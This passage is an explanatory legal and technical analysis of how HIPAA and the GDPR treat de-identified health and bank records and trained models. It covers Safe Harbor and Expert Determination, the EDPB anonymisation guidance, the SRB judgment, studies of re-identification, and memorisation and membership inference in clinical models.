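If the bank used the marketing model to target loan offers at people who seemed likely to repay, it would be assessing creditworthiness. The AI Act's high-risk duties could then apply from December 2027.

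For an American bank, the rules for the two models would differ less if it trained both in-house than if it hired a vendor. It could send a vendor transactions for fraud detection without giving customers a notice or an opt-out, but to send them for marketing its own products, it would have to inform customers and sign a confidentiality agreement with the vendor. If it gave the data to a sister company for that company's own marketing, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would generally entitle customers to opt out.

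Pre-training one model on all transactions and fine-tuning it for each task may be cheaper than building separate models. Revolut did this with PRAGMA for fraud, credit and customer profitability. For the EU bank, this approach makes the purposes harder to separate. A justification based on fraud does not cover pre-training that also serves marketing, so the bank would have to justify the shared training for both. The bank would be safer using the fraud model's weights only for fraud and building a separate, smaller marketing model from the records of customers who agreed.

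## When do records stop counting as personal data?

A hospital or bank could avoid most of the rules described so far by training on records that no longer identify anyone. HIPAA offers two procedures for removing identification, and health information that has gone through either one is no longer PHI. The GDPR has no equivalent procedure. Data is personal if someone could realistically identify a person from it, which depends on who holds the data and what else they can find out. Clinical notes can therefore fall outside HIPAA and still be personal data under the GDPR.

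### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor, in section 164.514(b)(2) of the HIPAA regulations, works from a list. The hospital removes 18 types of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of most ZIP codes
- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
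- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, a de-identified dataset may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains that parts of other identifiers must be removed too, so a dataset with patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers does not qualify.

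The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. HHS gives the example of a patient who had an unusually large number of babies at once. If the hospital knew that the press had covered the birth, removing the mother's name would not be enough. But actual knowledge must be clear and direct, and a hospital doesn't have it just because it has read studies on re-identification. Knowing about the experiments described below therefore doesn't prevent a hospital from using Safe Harbor.

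Safe Harbor allows some revealing details to stay in the record. It does not require a hospital to remove doctors' names, and HHS would let the hospital keep the words "Newark, NJ" in a note if nobody could tell whether they referred to the patient's home. The hospital must remove exact dates, although a limited data set may include them.

### Expert Determination

Under Expert Determination, a hospital can keep more detail if a person with suitable statistical or scientific knowledge finds that the risk of identification is very small. The expert considers whether the anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and documents the methods and results. HIPAA requires no particular degree or certificate.

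It also sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites this as an example of tying data release to a measured risk.

If the risk is too high, the expert can delete details, make them less precise or alter them slightly. In one of HHS's examples, a 15-year-old male and a 21-year-old female with neighbouring ZIP codes are both recorded as "under 30", with the same first four ZIP digits and no sex. Each record then matches at least one other on these details, which is called 2-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. HHS sets no value for k. The method suits tables better than clinical notes, where almost any sentence may contain an identifying detail.

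The finding applies to a particular dataset and recipient. An expert might accept exact admission dates for a research team that has signed a contract against re-identification, but not for publication online. Some experts set an expiry date on their findings, because technology and public information change.

Once a hospital has de-identified records by either method, HIPAA lets it sell them or train on them without a contract. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains. If the hospital or its business associate re-identifies a patient, that patient's information becomes PHI again.

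### Who could identify the person?

Under the GDPR's recitals, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. For records to stop counting as personal data, the likelihood of identification has to be insignificant in reality, though not necessarily zero, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It may be insignificant, for example, because identification would take disproportionate effort or because a law effectively prevents it.

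The draft guidelines define identifying someone as distinguishing that person from others so that he or she can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. An advertising firm that recognises a device on several websites and chooses adverts for its user is therefore processing personal data, even if it never learns who the user is.

Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with codes and separately stores the information needed to reverse the replacement. Suppose the illustrative EU bank replaces each card number in its training file with a random code and stores the list matching codes to card numbers elsewhere. The file is still personal data for the bank, which can use the list to look up any customer. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the file is also personal data for a company that receives it without the list.

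The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consulting firm Deloitte without telling the commenters it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB should have informed them.

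According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned. The same training file can therefore be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient. However, the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, so it depends on whether the controller can identify them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), as controller, had to tell people about the recipient, Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

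The court sent the case back to a lower court without finding that Deloitte's copy was anonymous. It applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions rather than the GDPR, but the EDPB relies on the judgment to interpret the GDPR. By the court's reasoning, a hospital that plans to send pseudonymised notes to an AI developer has to tell its patients, even if the developer cannot identify any of them.

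### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted on 7 July 2026, limit how far a company can benefit from the SRB judgment. If a hospital sends coded extracts to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them, the test is whether the institute could identify the patients. But if the recipient processes the data on the hospital's behalf, the test is whether the hospital could identify them. A vendor that fine-tunes a model for an EU hospital is therefore handling personal data, even if it could never identify a patient itself.

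If a company is reasonably likely to transfer a file to someone who could identify the people in it, the file can be personal data for the company too.

The draft describes two ways to assess a dataset. Under the contextual approach, the organisation examines what each relevant party could realistically do, including hackers if a leak is plausible. Under the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between parties and asks whether identification is possible with any means someone might use. The simplified approach is easier, but it may lead an organisation to treat anonymous data as personal. Either way, the organisation applies three criteria:

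- No Record Isolation means that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage means that nobody can connect the records to other information about the same person.
- No Inference means that nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about one person, beyond what general knowledge or data about the wider population would show.

The last criterion still allows a model to learn general patterns. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from an anonymised set of old loans that people with certain characteristics often default, and applies this to a new applicant. The bank's conclusion about the applicant does not make the old loan data personal, because the applicant was never in them. For someone who was in the data, the EDPB suggests comparing the inference with one drawn from the same data without that person's record. If the inference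 is supported only when the record is included, it depends on the person's own data.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, the organisation has to examine whether someone could actually single out a person as a result. The dataset is anonymous only if this is unlikely for everyone in it. If a few patients with rare diseases remain identifiable, the GDPR applies to the whole file unless the hospital handles their records separately.

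A contract that forbids re-identification counts for less under the GDPR than it may under HIPAA. The EDPB says a contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal ban and should only supplement technical measures. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, so data that are anonymous today may become personal later.

The consultation on the EDPB's July draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, and the EDPB may change the text before adopting it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the final guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion. Organisations that found their data anonymous under that opinion will not have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB recommends periodic checks.

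### The dispute over relative identifiability

Privacy groups worry about a definition of personal data that lets the same records count as personal for one company but not for another. A patient can't easily check a company's claim that it is unable to identify her, and if the claim is accepted, she loses her GDPR rights against that company.

*Context Is Not a Loophole*, a blog post, calls much of civil society's response "politically understandable, but legally poor". It argues that if anonymisation for a particular recipient becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep processing personal data under more complicated and less transparent arrangements. This is a good practical argument, because a hospital that gains nothing by removing names before it shares records has less reason to remove them.

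After the SRB judgment, the supporters of relative identifiability are also right about the law. The EDPB's rules on processors and onward transfers, and its view that a person can be identified without a name, answer part of the privacy groups' concern. The remaining difficulty is that each company makes the first assessment of its own ability to identify people, and a regulator may review that assessment only after something has gone wrong.

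The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added the relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. It would also have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for a recipient. The Council of the EU's October position keeps the existing definition and covers pseudonymised data in a separate article. Unless the Council and the European Parliament agree on a change, the SRB judgment remains the main authority on the question.

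### One record under both laws

Suppose a company in Munich buys de-identified records from a Boston hospital to train a model. The company is established in the EU, so the GDPR applies to it. The table follows one invented patient's record.

| Field | Original | After Safe Harbor | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Anna Reed | Removed | No longer identifies her |
| Record number | 4471902 | Random code | A pseudonym, which the hospital can reverse |
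| Date of birth | 14 March 1961 | 1961 | Narrows the search |
| Sex | Female | Female | Narrows the search |
| ZIP code | 02139 | 021 | Narrows the search to the Boston area |
| Admission | 3 February 2024 | 2024 | Helps someone who knows when she was ill |
| Diagnosis | A rare heart disease | Unchanged | May single her out |
| Doctor | Dr Paul Stein | Unchanged | Narrows the search to his patients |
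| Occupation | School bus driver | Usually unchanged | People who know her may recognise her |
| Family history | Twin brother Mark died of the same disease | Mark's name removed | An obituary may connect the two |

HIPAA lets the hospital keep a way to reverse the random code, as long as it did not derive the code from information about the patient and doesn't disclose how to reverse it. The hospital's own copy is then no longer PHI. If a hospital in Munich had made the same file, its copy would still be personal data under the GDPR, because the hospital could look up the patient. Deleting the list of codes would not necessarily change this, because the hospital might still be able to match the file to its original records. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes how someone with access to the original collection can search it for phrases from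 a de-identified document and find the source.

The company that buys the file has no access to the original notes. If Anna Reed had a common form of heart failure and her record contained only the coded fields, thousands of people might match it, and the company could reasonably argue that the record was anonymous. If the record instead included notes mentioning a rare disease, her doctor's name, her job and her twin brother's death, anyone who found the brother's obituary might be able to identify her. The company should treat a file of such notes as personal data and would need an Article 9 exception to train on it, even though the hospital complied with HIPAA.

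### Finding identifiers in free text

Software that de-identifies clinical notes first has to find the identifiers. Older tools use dictionaries and patterns, such as the usual format of a telephone number. Other tools are models trained on notes in which people have marked every identifier. More recently, researchers have prompted large language models to return a note with its identifiers replaced.

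The software can replace a real name with a marker such as "[patient name]" or with an invented name. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that invented names help hide any real name the software misses, because a reader can't tell it apart from the false ones around it.

Researchers score these tools against notes marked by hand. Recall is the share of real identifiers that the software removes, and precision is the share of its removals that are real identifiers. If a set of notes contains 100 identifiers and the software removes 95 of them along with 5 harmless words, both scores are 95%. Low recall means that identifiers that expose patients stay in the notes, and low precision means that the software deletes medical information the model could have learned from.

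High recall can still leave many identifiers in a large archive. If the hospital group's 2 million notes contain 10 identifiers each, there are 20 million in total:

20,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 200,000 identifiers left at 99% recall

If the software missed identifiers at random, about 9.6% of the notes would contain at least one missed identifier (1 − 0.99^10). In practice, errors tend to cluster in unusual notes, so fewer notes would be affected, but some would contain several. The errors also differ in severity. Ford and colleagues point out that a single date of birth or part of a name is usually not enough to identify someone.

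The share of identifiers that language models remove varies with the notes, and it does not always reach 99%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96.0% of the identifiers, and 88.3% of its removals were correct. DeepSeek V3.2 removed more of them, 98.3%, but made 2,264 unnecessary removals, compared with Sonnet's 679. Stanford's TiDE, an established tool, removed 75.9%, though the researchers had switched off the list of patients' known identifiers that it normally uses. The paper also cites a test on 250 clinical letters in another language that reported removing about 99.2% of identifiers.

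Dates made up 72% of the identifiers, so the overall scores are a weaker measure of how well the models found harder kinds of identifiers. The models often missed local terms, such as the abbreviation "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings. When the researchers named these categories in the prompt, Sonnet missed 13 local identifiers instead of 61. They tested the new prompt on the same notes they had used to decide what to add, so it would probably help less on other notes. Some of the added categories, such as staff names, go beyond what Safe Harbor requires.

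The annotators who marked the notes by hand also missed identifiers. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all were real identifiers. A published recall score may be too high if annotators missed identifiers in the test notes.

A tool that scores well at one hospital may do poorly at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. A hospital should test any tool on a hand-marked sample of its own notes. It should also check that the medical content is intact, since a language model can alter a note when rewriting it. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) measures this loss of clinical information.

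### A unique record is not an identified person

Many studies of re-identification count unique records, which is easier than identifying the people in them. HHS gives the example of a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. His record is unique in the dataset, but someone who knows a 25-year-old man from that region can't be sure the record is his. To put a name to a record, an attacker also needs a source that contains names, such as a voter register, and shares enough details with the record. A series of blood pressure readings may be unique, but it seldom appears next to a name in public.

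Safe Harbor makes matching on basic demographics much harder. According to estimates HHS cites, the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. If the date of birth is reduced to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, the share falls to 0.04%.

Other details can raise the risk of re-identification again. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* simulated doctors describing patients to a chatbot one detail at a time, without direct identifiers. By the end, 79.9% of the patients matched fewer than five records in the cohort. The records were synthetic and the researchers identified nobody, but the result shows how software that checks each message or note separately can miss a risk that builds up across them.

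### Experiments that tried to identify people

*Risks to Patient Privacy* recounts the best-known attack on hospital data, in which Latanya Sweeney matched 35 of 81 people named in news stories to their records released by Washington State. Washington was one of 30 states that released hospital data without meeting HIPAA's de-identification standard, so the attack shows what Safe Harbor is meant to prevent.

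Attacks on data that do meet the standard have had much lower success rates, at least when they relied on demographics. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* cites earlier rates of 0.013% and 0.04%. For its own test, researchers used records from an environmental health study, which also described participants' homes. Even with birth years given only in ranges of 10 or 20 years, they correctly named 1 of 32 participants in one community and none in the other two.

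Language models can infer details that de-identification software has removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone. They then trained a small language model to predict the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the local area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note.

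The model predicted sex correctly in more than 99.7% of cases. Its AUROC for predicting borough was 0.78 on de-identified notes and 0.83 on the originals, so removing identifiers hid little about where patients lived. Even with the diagnosis alone, the AUROC was 0.59, somewhat better than guessing.

The researchers then calculated how often an attacker could find the right patient by matching these predictions to a list of all the patients and picking one of the matches at random:

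chance of success = chance that the group includes the patient × 1 / size of the group

For example, if a group of 100 people included the right patient 34% of the time, the chance of picking that patient would be 0.34%. This was also the highest chance the team found across many settings, about 37 times the best result from always guessing the most common values.

The 0.34% is a calculated maximum, not a count of people the researchers identified. The attacker would need the hospital's complete patient list and labelled notes from the same hospital, though 1,000 notes were enough to do better than guessing. Several of the six facts, including sex, year and type of insurance, are not on the Safe Harbor list, so a de-identified record may state them. The attacker would be wrong more than 99% of the time and would not know which guesses were right. Under the EDPB's draft, a technique is not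 effective if its user can't tell which result is correct, so this attack alone would probably not make the notes personal data. Jiang and colleagues argue that a real attacker could use social media to narrow the choice, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Agents that search the web have identified people from other kinds of text. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave widely available models 24 interviews with scientists from a public dataset released by Anthropic. The models linked six of the interviews to specific published works and in some cases identified the interviewee. Scientists are easier to identify than most patients because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names. Patients who write about their illness online, or whose accident was reported in the news, may be just as easy to identify.

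Older tests of anonymised text may underestimate this threat because, as *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes, they measured defences only against language models without web search. Restricting access to the notes makes such an attack harder, since an agent can't search for details from notes it has never seen. Ford and colleagues consider the risk from clinical text very low when it is both de-identified and kept in a secure environment. That conclusion does not extend to notes that a hospital sells or publishes.

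### The notes and the payments

The hospital group's vendor offered a discount if it could use de-identified notes to improve its product. Expert Determination would suit this arrangement better than Safe Harbor. Safe Harbor requires the group to remove every recognisable listed identifier, wherever it appears in a note, with no allowance for a 1% error rate. An expert can measure how many identifiers the software misses, consider the vendor's security and contract, and decide whether the remaining risk of re-identification is very small. The group should have the notes de-identified before they leave its systems, and should limit any permission for the vendor to pass them on.

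The EU bank can't use either HIPAA method, and deleting names from its 5 million customers' transactions would not make the data anonymous. Research cited in AgentDoxx found that a few card transactions can be enough to single out one person in a dataset. A colleague who knew where a customer had lunch on four days might be able to find her record and see what else she bought.

The bank also keeps the original transactions, so the training copy remains personal data for the bank. It should still replace names and card numbers with codes, because this reduces the harm from a leak and supports its case for relying on legitimate interests. If the bank wants to share data that the GDPR doesn't cover, totals over large groups, such as monthly fraud losses by type of merchant, are much easier to anonymize than individual payment histories.

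## Does a trained model still contain the people it was trained on?

A model trained on personal records may contain personal data. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, language models trained on clinical notes reproduced passages from individual patients' notes, while a model trained on coded hospital records revealed much less. If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing and using it, and people may be able to demand erasure; the GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model. HIPAA has no rule specifically for model weights, so American hospitals have to rely on its general definitions.

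### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model trained on the records of thousands of heart failure patients should learn which drugs they usually take. If it can also finish a sentence from one patient's note in the doctor's exact words, it has memorised part of that note.

Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to extract training data. They give the model the start of a record or some facts about a patient, let it continue, and compare the result with the real record. Many count it as a match when at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) are identical. This standard misses paraphrases and counts stock phrases that reveal nothing.

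In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record:

loss = −(1/n) × sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. Knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals a lot about them if all the records came from an HIV clinic, but little if they came from a large bank's whole customer base.

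### Six tests on coded hospital records

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) reports six tests on EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next codes in a patient's history. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a version of the de-identified Boston hospital collection, so the researchers could compare its outputs with the real records.

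In the first test, the model generated the next 100 codes for about 3,000 training patients. The team measured how far these codes were from each patient's real history, allowing for codes with similar medical meanings and penalising events at the wrong time. The predictions improved as the prompt grew to 50 codes, but the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests, usually with normal results.

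The second test covered sensitive diagnoses. The team removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from each prompt, generated many continuations of it, and counted the diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of them.

| Type of diagnosis | Patients who have it | Predicted from demographics alone | Recall with 50 codes | Precision with 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | None | 1.8% | 41.1% |
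| Substance abuse | 6.7% | None | 8.4% | 57.7% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | None | 11.4% | 72.1% |

EHRMamba2 uses age as its only demographic fact, and it never predicted a sensitive diagnosis from age alone. When given 50 codes, it predicted a mental health diagnosis 202 times and was right about 146 times, but it missed almost nine in ten of the patients who had one.

A correct prediction can come from medical inference rather than memorisation. One prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who left the emergency department soon after arriving, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no relevant clue in that prompt and flagged the prediction as possible memorisation, but heavy drinking is a common cause of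 falls, so this could be inference too.

The fifth test changes only one personal detail in the prompt to try to tell whether a model is recalling a particular person or applying a general pattern. If it is applying a general pattern, its prediction should stay much the same for a patient a year older, but if it is recalling one person, the prediction should change sharply once the detail no longer fits. When the team varied patients' ages, predictions of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse stayed similar at neighbouring ages, which suggests the model was applying a general pattern.

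To check that this test can detect memorisation, the team planted a memory in a toy model, so that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 produced a 9. When they changed the first digit, only about 2.5% of sequences produced a 9. Real memorisation may be much weaker than this planted example, and many patients share an age, so a model could pass the test even if it has memorised some patients.

The other three tests found little:

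- **Probing (T3).** The team trained a classifier to read sensitive diagnoses from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents a patient's history. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing.
- **Membership inference (T4).** Scores for training patients and other patients did not differ significantly, even though the attacker had up to 1,024 tokens of each history.
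- **Subgroups (T6).** The model predicted no sensitive diagnoses for patients aged 85 or over, who are easier to identify because there are few of them. Among diagnoses that appear only once in the training data, two raised concern: dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode. Both are so closely related to the sensitive categories that ordinary association may explain the result.

These results are reassuring about EHRMamba2, but they may not apply to models trained on clinical notes, which contain names and distinctive wording that codes do not.

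### Models trained on notes

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) found much more leakage. The researchers trained an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including depression, HIV and abortion. The researchers asked the model to write a note about a patient, varying how much an attacker was assumed to know about the patient.

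| What the attacker knows | Mean AUROC for sensitive diagnoses | Difference from similar patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.568 | +0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.593 | +0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.739 | +0.223 |

The last column is a better test of memorization than changing a patient's age. It compares training patients with people of similar age, sex and number of notes whose records weren't in the training data. The model did no better on training patients when prompted with public facts, but much better when prompted with appointment details. Inference from the prompt can't explain that advantage.

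The appointment details were the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location, all of which might appear in a reminder email. When given these details, the model copied passages from the patient's real notes in 95.9% of its outputs. Each output with copied passages drew on an average of 2.81 different notes.

When the model disclosed that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. But about half of the test patients had had an abortion, compared with about 8% of the patients in the training data. At the 8% rate, the same performance would make roughly 80% of disclosures correct, which is still enough to do serious harm.

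Some of the copying was harmless. Template text, such as lists of normal findings, made up 36% of the copied tokens, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. The team tested a model that had not been further trained as a chatbot, and did not test de-identified notes. De-identification would remove the names and dates that made up most of the information in the attacker's prompt, but an attacker could still use details such as a patient's occupation.

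In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose patients using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. After fine-tuning, one model's first diagnosis was correct 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. The same model reproduced 3,192 pieces of PHI when the team gave it the beginnings of records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages and 901 were names, apparently including doctors' names. In a manual check of 200 outputs, the team also found 98 sensitive details outside the standard PHI categories, such as histories of substance use.

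Models can memorise names they don't need for their task. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries. They then gave it the text just before a person's name, plus the name's first letter. The model's top answer was correct 91 times, compared with 25 before fine-tuning.

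A matching name is weak evidence of memorisation. When the team in the same experiment counted a match with any name in the dataset, the fine-tuned model produced 11,754 matches and the original model, which had never seen the records, produced 9,638. Most of the matches were therefore probably guesses at common names.

There is less evidence on financial data. Szep and colleagues also tested about 30,000 synthetic financial texts in seven languages and extracted names somewhat more often in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish. None of these studies tested a model trained on real bank transactions.

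### What makes memorisation likelier

Repetition increases memorisation because each copy of a passage moves the weights in the same direction. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next. In the family practice data, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. But Szep and colleagues found that a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Removing duplicates before training should reduce memorisation, but it won't eliminate it.

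Longer training also makes memorisation more likely, and stopping when accuracy peaks does not prevent it. Li and colleagues found that memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The model copied a passage of at least 30 tokens in 7.53% of their tests by the seventh pass and in 11.61% by the tenth, when accuracy had fallen.

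Small datasets are risky because developers often train on them many times. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, found that models fine-tuned on even small sets of medical and legal conversations could leak the synthetic personal details in them. But Szep and colleagues found less leakage from 2,553 pathology reports than from the much larger set of discharge summaries, perhaps because the reports contained fewer identifiers.

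Rare cases are a concern because general patterns don't predict them, so a model can reduce its error on an unusual detail only by storing it. The tests on EHRMamba2 found no clear sign that it had stored such details. But if a model leaks a rare case, the patient is easier to identify.

How much a model reveals also depends on how much the attacker already knows. In the Yale experiment, the share of copied passages rose from 2.29% when the prompt included 50 tokens of the record to 28.17% when it included 500. Some of that text was predictable without fine-tuning, since the same model scored 7.24% with 500 tokens when it had not been fine-tuned.

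### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference has had mixed success against medical models. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llemr, a model fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's training data and 10,000 others. The model's average loss was 1.962 on the training pairs and 2.216 on the others, which is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 14% rather than 11%.

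The difference was too small to help an attacker much. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the outside pairs as training data, the attack correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs, or 146 correct flags for every 100 false ones. Rewording the questions changed the results little.

Another model may be far more vulnerable to this kind of attack. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that one attack on the same small Llama model correctly identified 2.4% of the training examples from one medical dataset and 41.2% from another, again while wrongly flagging 1% of the examples that weren't used in training. A hospital therefore has to test its own model on its own data.

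### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Information about people can remain in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely, given all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use:

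- extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, and
- obtaining such data through queries, whether or not the user intends to.

This must hold for every person in the training data. A model that has memorised the data of one patient with a rare disease could fail, even if it reveals nothing about a million others. A model built to reproduce someone's data, such as one that copies a person's voice, always fails.

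The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than one anyone can download. The controller must still consider unintended access, such as theft of the weights.

The family practice model would almost certainly fail this test if outsiders could query it. EHRMamba2 is more likely to pass, but the EDPB warns that resisting the attacks tested does not show that a model would resist others.

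The EDPB expects regulators to ask for evidence of anonymity. A controller should keep records of:

- how it selected the training data and removed or pseudonymised identifiers
- training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy
- the amount of training data relative to the number of weights
- who attacked the model, when, by what methods and with what results
- any impact assessment and the advice of its data protection officer
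- what it told users of the model about the remaining risks.

A model with many weights and little training data has more room to store individual records. The family practice model had about nine weights for every token of notes. If the controller's documentation doesn't support the claim that a model is anonymous, a regulator can find that the controller has broken the GDPR's accountability principle.

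### The view that language models store no personal data

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg took a different view five months before the EDPB's opinion. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models contain no personal data, although their inputs and outputs may. On this view, storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and nobody can demand that their data be erased from the weights.

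Software splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments ("M", "ia", "Mü", "ller"), and a model's weights record how fragments relate to each other across the whole training set. The authority's main argument is that neither the fragments nor the weights point to a person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle number does.

Many file formats break text into pieces that mean nothing alone, and the result is still personal data if someone can get the text back. That models also break text into such pieces is therefore not a convincing reason to treat every model as anonymous. The EDPB similarly says that encoded information can still relate to a person.

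Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. Attacks on models often require expertise, and the attacker usually needs the original training data to tell whether an output is memorized or made up. EU case law may allow a model to count as anonymous if extracting personal data from it would take disproportionate effort or break the law. That could well apply to a hospital's internal model that produces only a risk score. It is harder to argue for the family practice model, where an attacker needed only the contents of an appointment reminder and, for some diagnoses, most disclosures were correct.

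When it opened a public consultation on AI models, Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

Courts have reached opposite conclusions about memorisation in copyright cases. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) compares two rulings from November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court found that an image model's weights did not store the works it was trained on. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's model contained reproductions of nine song lyrics, because simple prompts produced them almost word for word. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which is also not an exact copy of a song.

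Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court relied on scientific literature about memorisation and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. The court reached a similar conclusion about a music model in *GEMA v Suno* on 31 July 2026. Conventus Law reports that it prohibited Suno from reproducing works in Germany through memorisation in the model. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal.

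These copyright rulings concern whether a model reproduces a work, so they do not settle the question under the GDPR, which depends on whether someone can identify a person. The Munich ruling still undermines Hamburg's main argument, because the court found reproductions in the weights without finding that the text was stored there in its original form. Simmons & Simmons considers the OpenAI ruling unconvincing and expects the EU's Court of Justice to decide eventually whether language models store data. Until then, the EDPB's case-by-case test is the safer guide, because national regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of it.

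### HIPAA has no specific rule for weights

HIPAA's regulations don't mention model weights. The closest official statement comes from HHS, which wrote in its stalled Security Rule proposal that HIPAA protects PHI in prediction models. HHS assumed there that a model can contain PHI but didn't explain how to tell whether one does.

The definition of PHI partly answers this question, because it depends on whether someone could reasonably use the information to identify the patient. A model's weights plausibly meet this definition if someone can extract a named patient's diagnosis from them, but plausibly don't if they produce only a readmission score and resist extraction.

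HIPAA's de-identification methods are hard to apply to model weights. Safe Harbor tells a hospital to remove listed identifiers, but an engineer can't find a name among 9 billion weights and delete it. Expert Determination is more promising because an expert could attack the model and judge whether the risk of identifying a patient is very small. HHS has not confirmed that either method works for weights. De-identifying the notes before training is simpler because the hospital then doesn't have to apply either method to the weights.

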